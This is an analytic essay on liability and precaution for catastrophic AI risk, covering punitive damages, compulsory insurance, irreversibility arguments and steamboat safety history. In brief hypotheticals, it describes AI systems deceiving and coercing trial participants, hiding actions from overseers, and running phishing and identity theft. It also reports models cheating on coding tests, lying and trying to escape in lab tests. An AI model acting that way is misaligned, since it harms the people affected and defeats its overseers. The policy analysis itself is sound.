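Fear of bankruptcy may well lead some managers to spend more on precautions than the model predicts, but bankruptcy is equally bad for the owners whether the accident does $11 billion of harm or $100 billion. Suppose the firm could build a containment system that reduced the harm from $100 billion to $20 billion without making the accident any less likely. The system would reduce expected harm to society by $800 million a year but save the firm nothing. Liability also adds little deterrence if the accident would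 destroy the business anyway, for example because every customer would leave.

The judgment-proof problem arises, by definition, in every catastrophic failure. It is less of a problem for ordinary accidents, including many that people find shocking. A company worth $10 billion has good reason to prevent an explosion that would cause $500 million in damage if it expects the victims to win in court.

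### Charging for accidents that could have been worse

If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, a court might collect them earlier. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed this for AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the way it happened suggests that it could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen.

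Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the injured participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

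To apply the same approach to the $10 billion firm, suppose its product also has a 5 per cent chance each year of a $100 million accident caused by the same flaw, and that the safeguard would cut this to 2.5 per cent. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident make the safeguard worth another $2.5 million a year to the firm, for a total of $52.5 million. The firm needs another $147.5 million a year to break even. Since the safeguard prevents the smaller accident in 2.5 per cent of years, punitive damages of about $5.9 billion ($147.5 million ÷ 0.025) would make up the difference, and the firm could pay that and survive.

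This makes one particular safeguard worth buying, but the firm still does not bear the whole risk. A catastrophe would leave $90 billion unpaid and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, so the expected shortfall is $900 million a year. To collect that through the smaller accident, which happens in 5 per cent of years, the court would have to award $18 billion, but it could collect at most the firm's entire $10 billion. The judgment-proof problem therefore remains in a milder form, because the firm would pay only up to $300 million a year for a safeguard with these effects, while society would benefit from one costing up to about $500 million.

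Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). A plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm that nobody could practically compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. E_P measures how far precautions against injuries like the plaintiff's also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve those injuries also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut it by only 10 per cent. E_A is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

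For the firm above, N is $900 million, C_P is $100 million, C_T is $5 million (5 per cent of $100 million) and the last ratio is 1, which gives $18 billion again. But Weil also suggests that finding C_T mostly means adding up the harm the system actually did. A jury that did this would set C_T at $100 million instead of $5 million and award only $900 million. The safeguard would then be worth $75 million a year to the firm, which would decline it. The clinical trial example has the same weakness, because an award of $2 billion is large enough only if some such scandal was nearly certain. If its chance was 5 per cent, the award would have to be $40 billion. The two ways of finding C_T give closer results for a system that millions of people use, since it may cause some smaller harm almost every year.

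The firm could also make the small accidents rarer without making the catastrophe any less likely. Suppose a patch costing $20 million a year would do this by halving the chance of the $100 million accident. With punitive damages fixed at $5.9 billion, the firm buys the patch because it saves $150 million a year. The $200 million safeguard would then save only $125 million, so the firm declines it again. Weil recognizes this danger, and his formula would double the award after the patch because the smaller accident is now half as likely. The firm would then gain nothing by hiding the flaw unless it could eliminate the smaller accidents completely. But the $18 billion award before the patch was already more than the court could collect, so doubling it to $36 billion would make no difference.

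American courts could not easily adopt the proposal under current law. They award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and have been reluctant to allow awards that are many times the compensation. The $5.9 billion award is 59 times the compensation, and the award in Weil's clinical trial is 200 times. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) also acknowledges that no precedent bases such damages on a harm that never happened. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but that legislation is more likely to.

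Replying to readers, Weil conceded that his framework would not work well if key decision-makers expect small, revealing accidents to be rare. In the running example, if the smaller accident had an annual chance of 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, full correction would require $900 billion.

### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson scheme

The law can also require firms to buy insurance for harm they could not pay for themselves. Few would buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 in assets could cause $100,000 of harm. If he buys full cover, 70 percent of his premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear.

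Suppose the law required the $10 billion firm to insure against the full $100 billion. A fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The firm would save $500 million by spending $200 million, so it would buy the safeguard. It would withdraw the product if it could not earn enough from it to cover the premium and the safeguard.

All this depends on whether the insurer can tell that the safeguard is in place and working. If it cannot, it charges the same premium either way, and the firm saves nothing by taking care. Compulsory insurance then removes even the $50 million incentive that the fear of bankruptcy provided. Shavell's example is an electric utility with a net worth of $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Because it is well insured, it might cut back on inspections or staff training that the insurer cannot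 see. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), also by Shavell, likewise concludes that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens it when they cannot.

Insurers can usually check equipment, such as sprinklers, more easily than conduct. For a frontier developer, much of the relevant care lies in how long it tests a model, how seriously it takes an odd result and whether it delays a release. An insurer would need good access to the company and an understanding of careful testing to judge these things.

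A legislature could instead require a minimum level of wealth. This keeps out firms that would take risks because others would bear the losses, but also some that could cover their expected losses. In another of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily afford the expected losses.

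The United States has required nuclear plant owners to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act capped what plant owners could owe the public after an accident, partly to encourage private investment. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners must buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. The American Nuclear Society reports that the requirement rose to this amount in January 2024, up from $450 million.

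If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all the covered reactors share the excess, whichever plant failed. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the pool. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* also lists a possible surcharge of 5 per cent, about $7.9 million per reactor. The total available for one accident is a little over $16 billion. If that runs out, Congress has to decide whether to provide more.

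After a $100 billion accident, the scheme would therefore pay about 16 cents for each dollar of harm. It spreads losses better than it deters them, because the owner of the failed reactor pays no more per reactor into the shared pool than any other owner. The prospect of losing the plant is also a strong incentive to take care, but the main pressure comes from licensing and inspection.

Some writers have suggested the Act as a model for AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, see some merit in it, since the prospect of a liability cap could persuade frontier developers to accept rigorous safety standards and documentation. They also note that a cap does not limit the harm itself. Weil rejects the model. He thinks a cap is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do this for an arbitrarily capable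 AI system. He therefore argues that developers or their insurers should bear the risk of the largest losses. His point about deterrence is persuasive, but removing the cap would not give a developer the money to pay for such losses.

Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay in full for the harm it causes, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is. A formula might approximate that risk from the company's computing power and AI revenue. He expects companies to watch one another more closely as a result, and perhaps to set up mutual insurance or share safety techniques.

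If the $10 billion firm had five rivals of the same size, they could contribute up to $50 billion after a catastrophe. The safeguard would save them a combined $250 million a year, so they would be better off paying for it themselves than letting the firm go without it. The firm's own incentive would not change, so the scheme works only if the rivals can find out what the firm is doing and agree on how to respond. Each rival would also prefer that the other four paid. The amount the industry could cover would still be limited. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times what the nuclear scheme can pay. Weil estimates that making several parties jointly liable would raise the largest harm they could compensate by less than a factor of ten.

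### Proof, and the law on AI so far

Every calculation above assumes that the victims win. According to Weil, existing American law generally requires people harmed by an AI system to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. They must identify a precaution the company should have taken that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count as one.

Courts ask fairly narrow questions about whether someone took enough care. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask AI companies whether they followed well-established safety practices, not whether anyone should have built such a system given how little is known about controlling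 it.

A company cannot always defend itself by saying that its competitors do the same. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. They argue from this that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry some legal weight. But they also stress that outsiders can see little of developers' testing and safety practices. A plaintiff who cannot find out what tests a company ran will struggle to show that it skipped one it should have run.

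Under strict liability, victims would have to prove that an AI system caused their injury, but not that its developer was careless. American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that create large risks even when people are careful. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Courts could add training and deploying unpredictable AI systems to this category, or legislatures could direct them to do so.

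A bill before the Rhode Island legislature in 2025, Senate Bill 358, took a narrower approach. Weil, who helped design it, describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides its actions. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer neglected. Under the bill, they could hold the developer liable without naming one. They would have to show that the conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

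At about the same time, the US House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations in its budget bill. The Senate removed it in July 2025. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive was more specific about the duty of care, but, as Kierans and colleagues note, the EU abandoned it in early 2025. The EU had already revised its general rules on defective products in 2024 to cover software, and gave member states until December 2026 to put them into national law.

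Weil's more ambitious ideas were still proposals in early 2026. Harvard Law School's announcement of a February talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get affordable insurance could not deploy the model unless its investors put up enough capital for it to insure itself. Weil admits that this requirement is a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. Like any legal duty to carry insurance, it is a form of accountability before the harm.

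### Liability when people disagree about the risk

The best argument for liability is that a legislature can make developers pay for the harm they cause without first agreeing on the size of the risk. As Weil points out, a licensing agency needs a view on how dangerous AI is before it can decide what to allow, and experts disagree enormously. Under liability, developers will face few claims and pay little if the optimists are right, but will owe a great deal if the pessimists are. Those who foresee large claims will be careful.

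Strict liability also gives a company a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of, because it pays for every accident and so gains from any cheap way of preventing one. Rules alone give it no incentive to do more than they require. This matters for AI because many of the necessary techniques do not exist yet.

But a company reduces only the risks its managers believe in. Suppose the managers of the $10 billion firm think the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in a million. Even if the firm could pay the whole $100 billion, they would expect to lose only $100,000 a year, so they would not spend $200 million on a safeguard. If they are wrong, they will find out only when the catastrophe happens. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also judges the risk. The insurer would still have to estimate that risk, and somebody would have to decide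 how much cover the law should require.

Punitive damages raise the same difficulty. The jury in the clinical trial case had to find that the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe was 0.2 per cent. If one expert testified that it was 2 per cent and another that it was 0.002 per cent, the award could be $20 billion or $20 million. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and that a jury is better placed to do so because it can see how a particular system failed. But he says elsewhere that the estimate should reflect what the defendant knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. On that view, experts may use the accident to choose which routes to catastrophe to examine, but they should not rate those routes as more probable because the accident happened. This is fair to the defendant, but it gives up much of the jury's advantage. Courts can compensate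 ordinary harms without estimating these probabilities, but they need the estimates to set punitive damages for the risk of catastrophes that compensation cannot cover.

Delay is a separate problem. A lawsuit may take years, and a court cannot set a rule until it hears a suitable case. By then a developer may have released several more generations of its product. Weil answers that deterrence comes from expecting to pay, so a legislature can help by making the rules clear in advance. This would work for a company that expects to be around for the judgment, but would do less to restrain one that expects to have failed or to dominate its market by then.

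Courts cannot hold a defendant liable for some harms. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model that anyone can download, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI, facing closer competition, rushes to release a dangerous system. If that system injures someone, no court would make Meta pay. Private lawsuits are also much less effective if the victims and the developer's assets are in different countries, or if a government takes over the developer.

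As Weil acknowledges, human extinction would leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. Developers would therefore have to pay for that risk through damages for earlier, smaller accidents. If a court valued each life at $10 million and counted only the roughly eight billion people now alive, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $80 billion in damages. But if a system's first serious failure were the catastrophe itself, there would be no earlier accident for which a court could award damages.

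## Irreversible failures and the limits of learning from error

Courts and the public act only after something has gone wrong. For most technologies this works tolerably well. When a bridge collapses, engineers find the bad weld, and builders make the next bridge differently. But learning this way requires that people survive the failure and have another chance to build.

The argument that reaction cannot suffice for irreversible failures has three premises and a conclusion:

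1. Reactive accountability corrects dangerous conduct only after a visible error.
2. Some errors leave nobody to respond, or do damage that no response can undo.
3. Some of these errors may come without a smaller error first.
4. For those failures, therefore, correction has to come before the failure.

The conclusion applies only to failures that fit both the second and third premises. It does not settle who should make the corrections or how much anyone should pay for them.

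### Bostrom on trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they reach and by whether the victims can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

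Bostrom argued that people learned to manage poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters like the one at Bhopal by trial and error. Such things have happened many times, and each time enough people survived to change their habits. People could not learn from an existential disaster in this way. He therefore called the reactive approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", unworkable. He wanted people to anticipate such disasters and be willing to bear the cost of preventing them.

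He also doubted that people would be frightened enough to act beforehand, because nobody has ever seen a disaster of this kind. Markets will tend to supply too little prevention, because whoever pays for it protects everyone else on Earth for free. Both points count against relying on latent public authority, which depends on the public already being alarmed.

Extinction is an extreme case. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical reading of Bostrom's essay, objects that he set the threshold unnecessarily high, since planetary-scale mass suffering falls into a lesser category if humanity can recover from it. This matters for accountability because survivors can use what they learn from an error only if they have a second case to apply it to. If an escaped organism ruins one lake, the people who live there can hold hearings, and their neighbours can use the findings to protect the next lake. Hearings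 held after a chemical destroyed the ozone layer could not help in this way, because there is no second ozone layer to protect. The second premise can therefore be true of failures well short of extinction.

The second premise is not true of every permanent loss, however. The law professor Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, pointed out that such losses can be trivial, as when a dentist pulls a wisdom tooth. Irreversibility is also usually a matter of how much repair would cost, and people can restore even some lost forests. The premise therefore applies only to losses that are both large and prohibitively expensive to reverse, and people will disagree about which costs are prohibitive.

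### Correction without an error

A critic can object to the first premise that developers may be careful because they anticipate the reaction to a failure, and that a scientist who expects to die in the accident has a stronger reason to be careful than any court could give. But this restraint depends on how accurately the scientist estimates the danger. An airline manager who underestimates the risk of crashes will learn otherwise from crash statistics. No such statistics exist for a failure that has never happened, so a scientist who underestimates its risk can go on doing so until it occurs.

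People can sometimes find a mistake by thinking before they act. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, some scientists worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They checked this by calculation and went ahead, and physicists now know that ignition was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time.

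The calculation protected the public without any earlier disaster, but it did not make the project accountable to the public. The people who checked the danger worked for the project building the bomb. The test was secret, so nobody outside could ask to see the calculation or refuse permission for the test. If the physicists had made a serious mistake, Lippmann's public would have learned of it only as they suffered the consequences. The example therefore supports the first premise as a claim about reactive accountability, but it also shows that learning does not always require an error.

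### Which failures give warning

The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because many dangerous technologies fail in small ways first. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania exposed poor management and errors in maintenance, operation and design. It was a financial disaster for the utility, but it served as a warning about reactors without exposing the public to much radiation. According to *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), the average dose to people living within fifty miles was less than 1 per cent of what they receive each year from natural sources.

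People can learn from a small failure only if they can work out what went wrong. In 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Engineers traced it to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable materials. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this example to contrast NASA with AI companies in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that when a model behaves strangely, AI companies retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause.

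Other failures build up slowly. The pesticide DDT had been in use for about twenty-five years before persuasive evidence of its harm accumulated, and Morone and Woodhouse note that lead and asbestos took even longer. These failures involved many small errors but no single visible breakdown. If a chemical destroyed 2 per cent of the original habitat each year and proof took twenty-five years, half the habitat would be gone before the authorities had enough evidence to act. They could then save the other half if the damage stopped when the spraying did. Greenhouse gases are worse in this respect because some of them stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

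Slow failures at least leave time for theory to identify the danger. In 1974 two scientists reported that the gases in aerosol sprays might deplete the ozone layer, which gave governments a reason to act before any epidemic of skin cancer. But it is hard to know which warnings to act on. When Morone and Woodhouse were writing, American companies sold more than sixty thousand chemicals, and nobody had the information needed to rank them by danger.

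If the atomic test could have ignited the atmosphere, it would have done so quickly, with no smaller failure beforehand to serve as a warning. Particle accelerators raised a similar fear, that a collision might create a form of matter that destroys the planet. In that case there was some evidence from nature, where cosmic rays have long collided at far higher energy densities. Bostrom finds this somewhat reassuring, but notes that some other feature of the experiments might matter.

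Whether a failure has a precursor can depend on luck. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who modified a mousepox virus while trying to develop a contraceptive for pest control. The modified virus killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half the vaccinated ones. Because mousepox does not affect humans, the unexpected result was a near miss, which suggested that a similar change might make smallpox deadlier. If someone had first got the same result with a human virus, and it had escaped, there would have been no earlier warning from an animal virus.

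Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is among the dangers that give no warning. They argue that a system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to shut it down. Harm also doesn't have to rise in step with ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Weaker systems could cause disasters, but people might draw the wrong lesson from them. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could argue that the world needed more capable AI to defend itself.

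This is a prediction about systems that nobody has built, and the essay's own evidence partly counts against it. The essay lists AI models that cheated on coding problems, lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests. Those look like small early errors, and AI systems have had more serious near misses since. The essay answers that people mostly ignored them. That may be true, but ignoring warnings is a different problem from a failure that comes without warning.

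Even so, the third premise is hard to reject. It requires only that such a failure may come without warning. To reject it for a new technology, a critic would have to show that a survivable failure would almost certainly come first. Survivable failures did come first with rockets and reactors, but that does not show that they would with an engineered virus.

### What waiting is worth

If developers must correct faults before release, even a safe product will usually arrive later than it could have. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out when a delay is worthwhile. Their example is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can preserve for recreation or open to loggers. If they preserve it, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot undo logging. Arrow and Fisher concluded that anyone estimating the expected benefits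 of an irreversible decision should subtract something for the options it closes off.

The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

An invented example shows how this works. A developer has a new product that will yield 10 in the first period if deployment begins now. After that it yields 100 if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.9, or a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. The expected value of deploying now is

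10 + (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.

If the developer waits for one period and learns whether the product is safe, it gives up the first 10 but then deploys only a safe product, so it can expect 0.9 × 100 = 90. The example assumes no special fear of losses. Waiting is worth 90 more than deploying immediately because the developer can still decide not to deploy if the product turns out to be unsafe.

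Now let the developer withdraw a dangerous product after the first period at a loss of 20. Deploying now yields

10 + (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 20) = 98,

which beats the 90 from waiting. Trying first is the right policy, as it is for most ordinary products, so long as the danger shows itself in time for the withdrawal.

Waiting has no advantage if nobody learns from it. After an idle period the odds are unchanged and the first 10 is lost, so deploying then has an expected value of −10. Never deploying would be better, since it yields 0, the same as deploying at once. A moratorium on a dangerous technology is therefore worth very little unless somebody uses the time to run tests or build defences. Fisher later made the point more generally, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, saying that the extra value exists when people are uncertain about costs and benefits, can expect to become less uncertain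 with time, and face at least one irreversible choice.

Irreversibility does not always favour waiting, either. In the example, a delay causes a loss of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 1,000 times the probability of danger. If that probability were 0.5 per cent, the delay would avoid an expected loss of only 5, and the developer should go ahead. If the potential loss were a million instead of 1,000, any probability above one in 100,000 would justify the delay. Much of the disagreement over precaution is about which of these numbers are realistic.

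People often learn about a product only by using it, so the developer might try it on one customer in a hundred. If the harm shrinks in proportion, the trial earns 0.1 and carries a 10 per cent chance of losing 10. The developer then deploys fully if the product is safe, which brings the expected value to 89.1, nearly as good as with free information. But the harm may not shrink, since a self-spreading organism can do as much damage after one release as after a hundred. The small trial then still has a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000, and the expected value falls to −9.9. The third premise matters so much because a developer who starts small still risks a full-sized failure when the harm does not shrink with the trial.

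The developer's interest may also differ from everyone else's. If a company can lose at most 50 because its victims could not collect more, it would expect 95 from deploying now and 90 from waiting. It would deploy even if it agreed with every probability in the example, so the value of waiting is not enough by itself to make a developer wait.

### Wildavsky's objection

All this assumes that the developer can learn which case holds without taking the risk. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted that people usually can. Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, he attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* (Wildavsky, 1979). He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Early models of anything are unreliable. They become safe because people find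 and fix their faults, and with fewer trials, more faults stay hidden.

Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two strategies. Anticipation tries to prevent harm before it happens, while resilience is the capacity to respond to the unexpected and overcome difficulties afterwards. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, argues that anticipation would require people to know what will happen, when, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs general resources such as wealth, knowledge and communication, which help against dangers that nobody predicted. Bostrom concedes part of this, since his own list of ways the world might end includes "something unforeseen".

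Poor foresight can still be worth having, however. If the invented developer had a test that never flagged a safe product but caught a dangerous one only half the time, waiting and testing would be worth 40, compared with 0 for deploying at once. The test would be useless only if it caught fewer than one dangerous product in ten. Wildavsky is right that nobody can anticipate everything, but a regulator can do some good without doing so. A test that also flagged many safe products would be worth less, as he would have expected.

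Wildavsky also argues, more troublingly, that too much anticipation could make a catastrophe more likely. Guarding against every conceivable danger is too expensive for small organisations, so activity ends up in a few large ones that all do things the same way. When something unexpected goes wrong, they respond uniformly and late, and society has already spent the resources it needs to recover. He preferred to spread the risk, and in energy policy he wanted several sources of power so that trouble with one would not be fatal.

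Variety works well in energy supply, where the nuclear industry can continue if the solar industry fails, but badly where a single failure can harm everyone. If each of ten laboratories independently has a 1 per cent chance each year of releasing a pandemic virus, the annual chance of at least one release is nearly 10 per cent. Adding laboratories spreads the research among more groups but raises this risk. There may be a good case for having several groups work on detection and vaccines, but a poor one for having several handle the virus.

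Wildavsky and Wildavsky also argue that caution can lead to deaths by making people poorer. They quote an estimate that, for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. The American death rate fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people in the early 1900s to 840 in 2003. This is strong evidence that growth and technology can make people safer, but weaker evidence for waiting until harm occurs. Deaths from typhoid and diphtheria fell from dozens per 100,000 to almost none, largely because cities treated their water and doctors vaccinated children before they fell ill. People learned those methods from terrible experience, but they had many epidemics to learn from.

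Wildavsky argued that erring on the side of safety counts the same harm twice, because a proper risk assessment already weighs how bad each outcome would be. This is a good objection to inflating the estimates, but it does not apply to the value of waiting, which follows from an ordinary expected-value calculation with no extra weight on the loss.

Wildavsky never proposed to leave everything to resilience. The 1979 letter proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the others as they came. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that resilience is usually better. Irreversible catastrophes are among the strongest candidates for prevention, since nobody can recover from extinction. People still disagree about how many dangers should be treated as exceptions and whether officials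 can identify them.

American experience with risky technology gives some support to the officials. Morone and Woodhouse studied five technological risks, including nuclear power and toxic chemicals. They expected to find that the government had bungled them, but found a surprisingly intelligent, though incomplete, process. Regulators tried to limit the damage from possible failures, sometimes assumed the worst, and ran tests instead of waiting for experience. No catastrophe had occurred in the United States. Morone and Woodhouse admit that this could be luck, or that some of the damage had not yet appeared. A couple of decades is also a short time to judge precautions against something that might happen once in several centuries.

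The same dispute has arisen over AI legislation. In a blog post, AEI (2024), a Washington think tank, used *Searching for Safety* to argue against California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed. It criticised the bill for assuming that a government committee could choose the proper safety measures. This is a fair criticism of rules that prescribe the same measures for every developer. A body that makes each developer defend its own methods needs less foresight, but it still has to be able to recognise a bad defence.

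### The risks of precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Sunstein (2003) summarized it as "better safe than sorry". Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) found weak versions like this one quite sensible.

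Sunstein objects to versions of the precautionary principle that cover only one danger, because there are often irreversible losses both from acting and from not acting. Cutting fossil fuel use to limit climate change may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which carry irreversible risks too. The principle would then seem to both require and forbid the cuts on the same grounds. Compliance can also cause irreversible losses, because a company may never recover the money it spends on special equipment.

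The developer's best choice can change when delay does lasting harm. Suppose the product is a vaccine, and people who would have received it die during the wait. If those deaths count as a loss of 95, waiting is worth −5, slightly worse than deploying at once, which is worth 0. Deploying still carries a 10 per cent chance of a huge loss, but the deaths from waiting now outweigh that risk.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The payment might be the cost of a delay, or of equipment that keeps a later choice open. The right amount depends on what would be lost with and without the precaution, and trivial harms do not qualify even if they are permanent.

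He also warned against treating all losses as sums of money. When people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that something unique is gone and no payment is equivalent to it. A figure like −1,000 leaves this out. It can still show when a delay makes sense, but it isn't a measurement of the loss.

Waiting can also mean different things depending on who waits. In the forest example, it means leaving the trees alone. In climate policy, people who wanted to "wait and learn" wanted governments to delay regulation while emissions continued, which let the irreversible process run. Advocates of early cuts preferred to "act, then learn". The same ambiguity arises with any technology that developers are already releasing. A legislature that postpones a decision until it has better evidence may believe it is keeping its options open even as developers close them. If nobody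 can recall the product, Arrow and Fisher's argument supports delaying its release but not delaying the law.

Bostrom wrote that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. But precaution can also go badly wrong, because an authority strong enough to override any country would be very dangerous in the wrong hands and might be impossible to remove. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, asks how researchers can stop people from using the catastrophes they study to justify dangerous actions. This worry is hard to dismiss because, under Bostrom's definition, a permanent world tyranny could itself be an existential disaster.

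That is a reason to prefer precautions that a later government can undo. Delaying a release for a year forgoes a year's benefits, but the regulator can lift the restriction if the tests go well. If the regulator instead makes the developer destroy its work and dismiss its staff, good test results will come too late. However, a temporary restriction may end before the tests have settled anything, and the regulator then has to make the same decision again with little new evidence.

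## What public reaction has achieved after past disasters

Trial and error makes people safer only if somebody acts on the errors. Governments often have. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, links nineteenth-century mining accidents to workplace safety laws, and railway accidents to rules on safety equipment. But a law that follows a disaster may not work, and many people may die before it passes. Two American cases, steamboats and drugs, have records good enough to check both points.

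### Steamboat boilers

In 1824 a boiler on the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill in Congress called for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the bill soon failed. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and five other states followed within about a decade. Each law covered only travel within the state, so it was almost useless on a river like the Mississippi.

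In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the House of Representatives then told the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, probably the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team ran experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. Meanwhile, a bill to require federal inspections failed in 1832.

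Congress passed the first federal safety law in 1838. The Senate had approved a bill early that year, and the explosion of the steamboat *Moselle* near Cincinnati in April, which killed 151 people, moved the House to act. The law was weak. Inspectors examined each boiler twice a year for a $5 fee from the owner, their only income, and the law gave them no criteria for failing one. Looking at a boiler without putting it under pressure revealed almost nothing. Congress hoped lawsuits would make owners careful, so it made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid.

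The law of 1852, passed 28 years after the *Aetna* disaster, was much stronger. It created the Steamboat Inspection Service, with government-paid inspectors who could refuse steamboat owners approval. They licensed engineers and pilots and could order changes to a boat at any time. Once a year they had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

During the delay between the two laws, from 1839 to 1852, 151 explosions on the western rivers killed about 1,560 people, an estimate made by multiplying the death rates that Langlois and colleagues give by their traffic figures. About 1,190 of them died in the last eight years. In the first eight years under the new law, about 580 people died, although passengers and crew travelled some 70 per cent more miles.

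Steamboats had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s, so the law accounts for only part of the improvement. To separate the effects of the 1838 and 1852 laws from this trend, Langlois and colleagues ran a regression on explosions per mile that allowed for time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The 1838 law had no detectable effect, although the death rate was about 60 per cent lower from 1839 to 1852 than in the previous eight years. The 1852 law reduced explosions by about 65 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 35 to 80 per cent.

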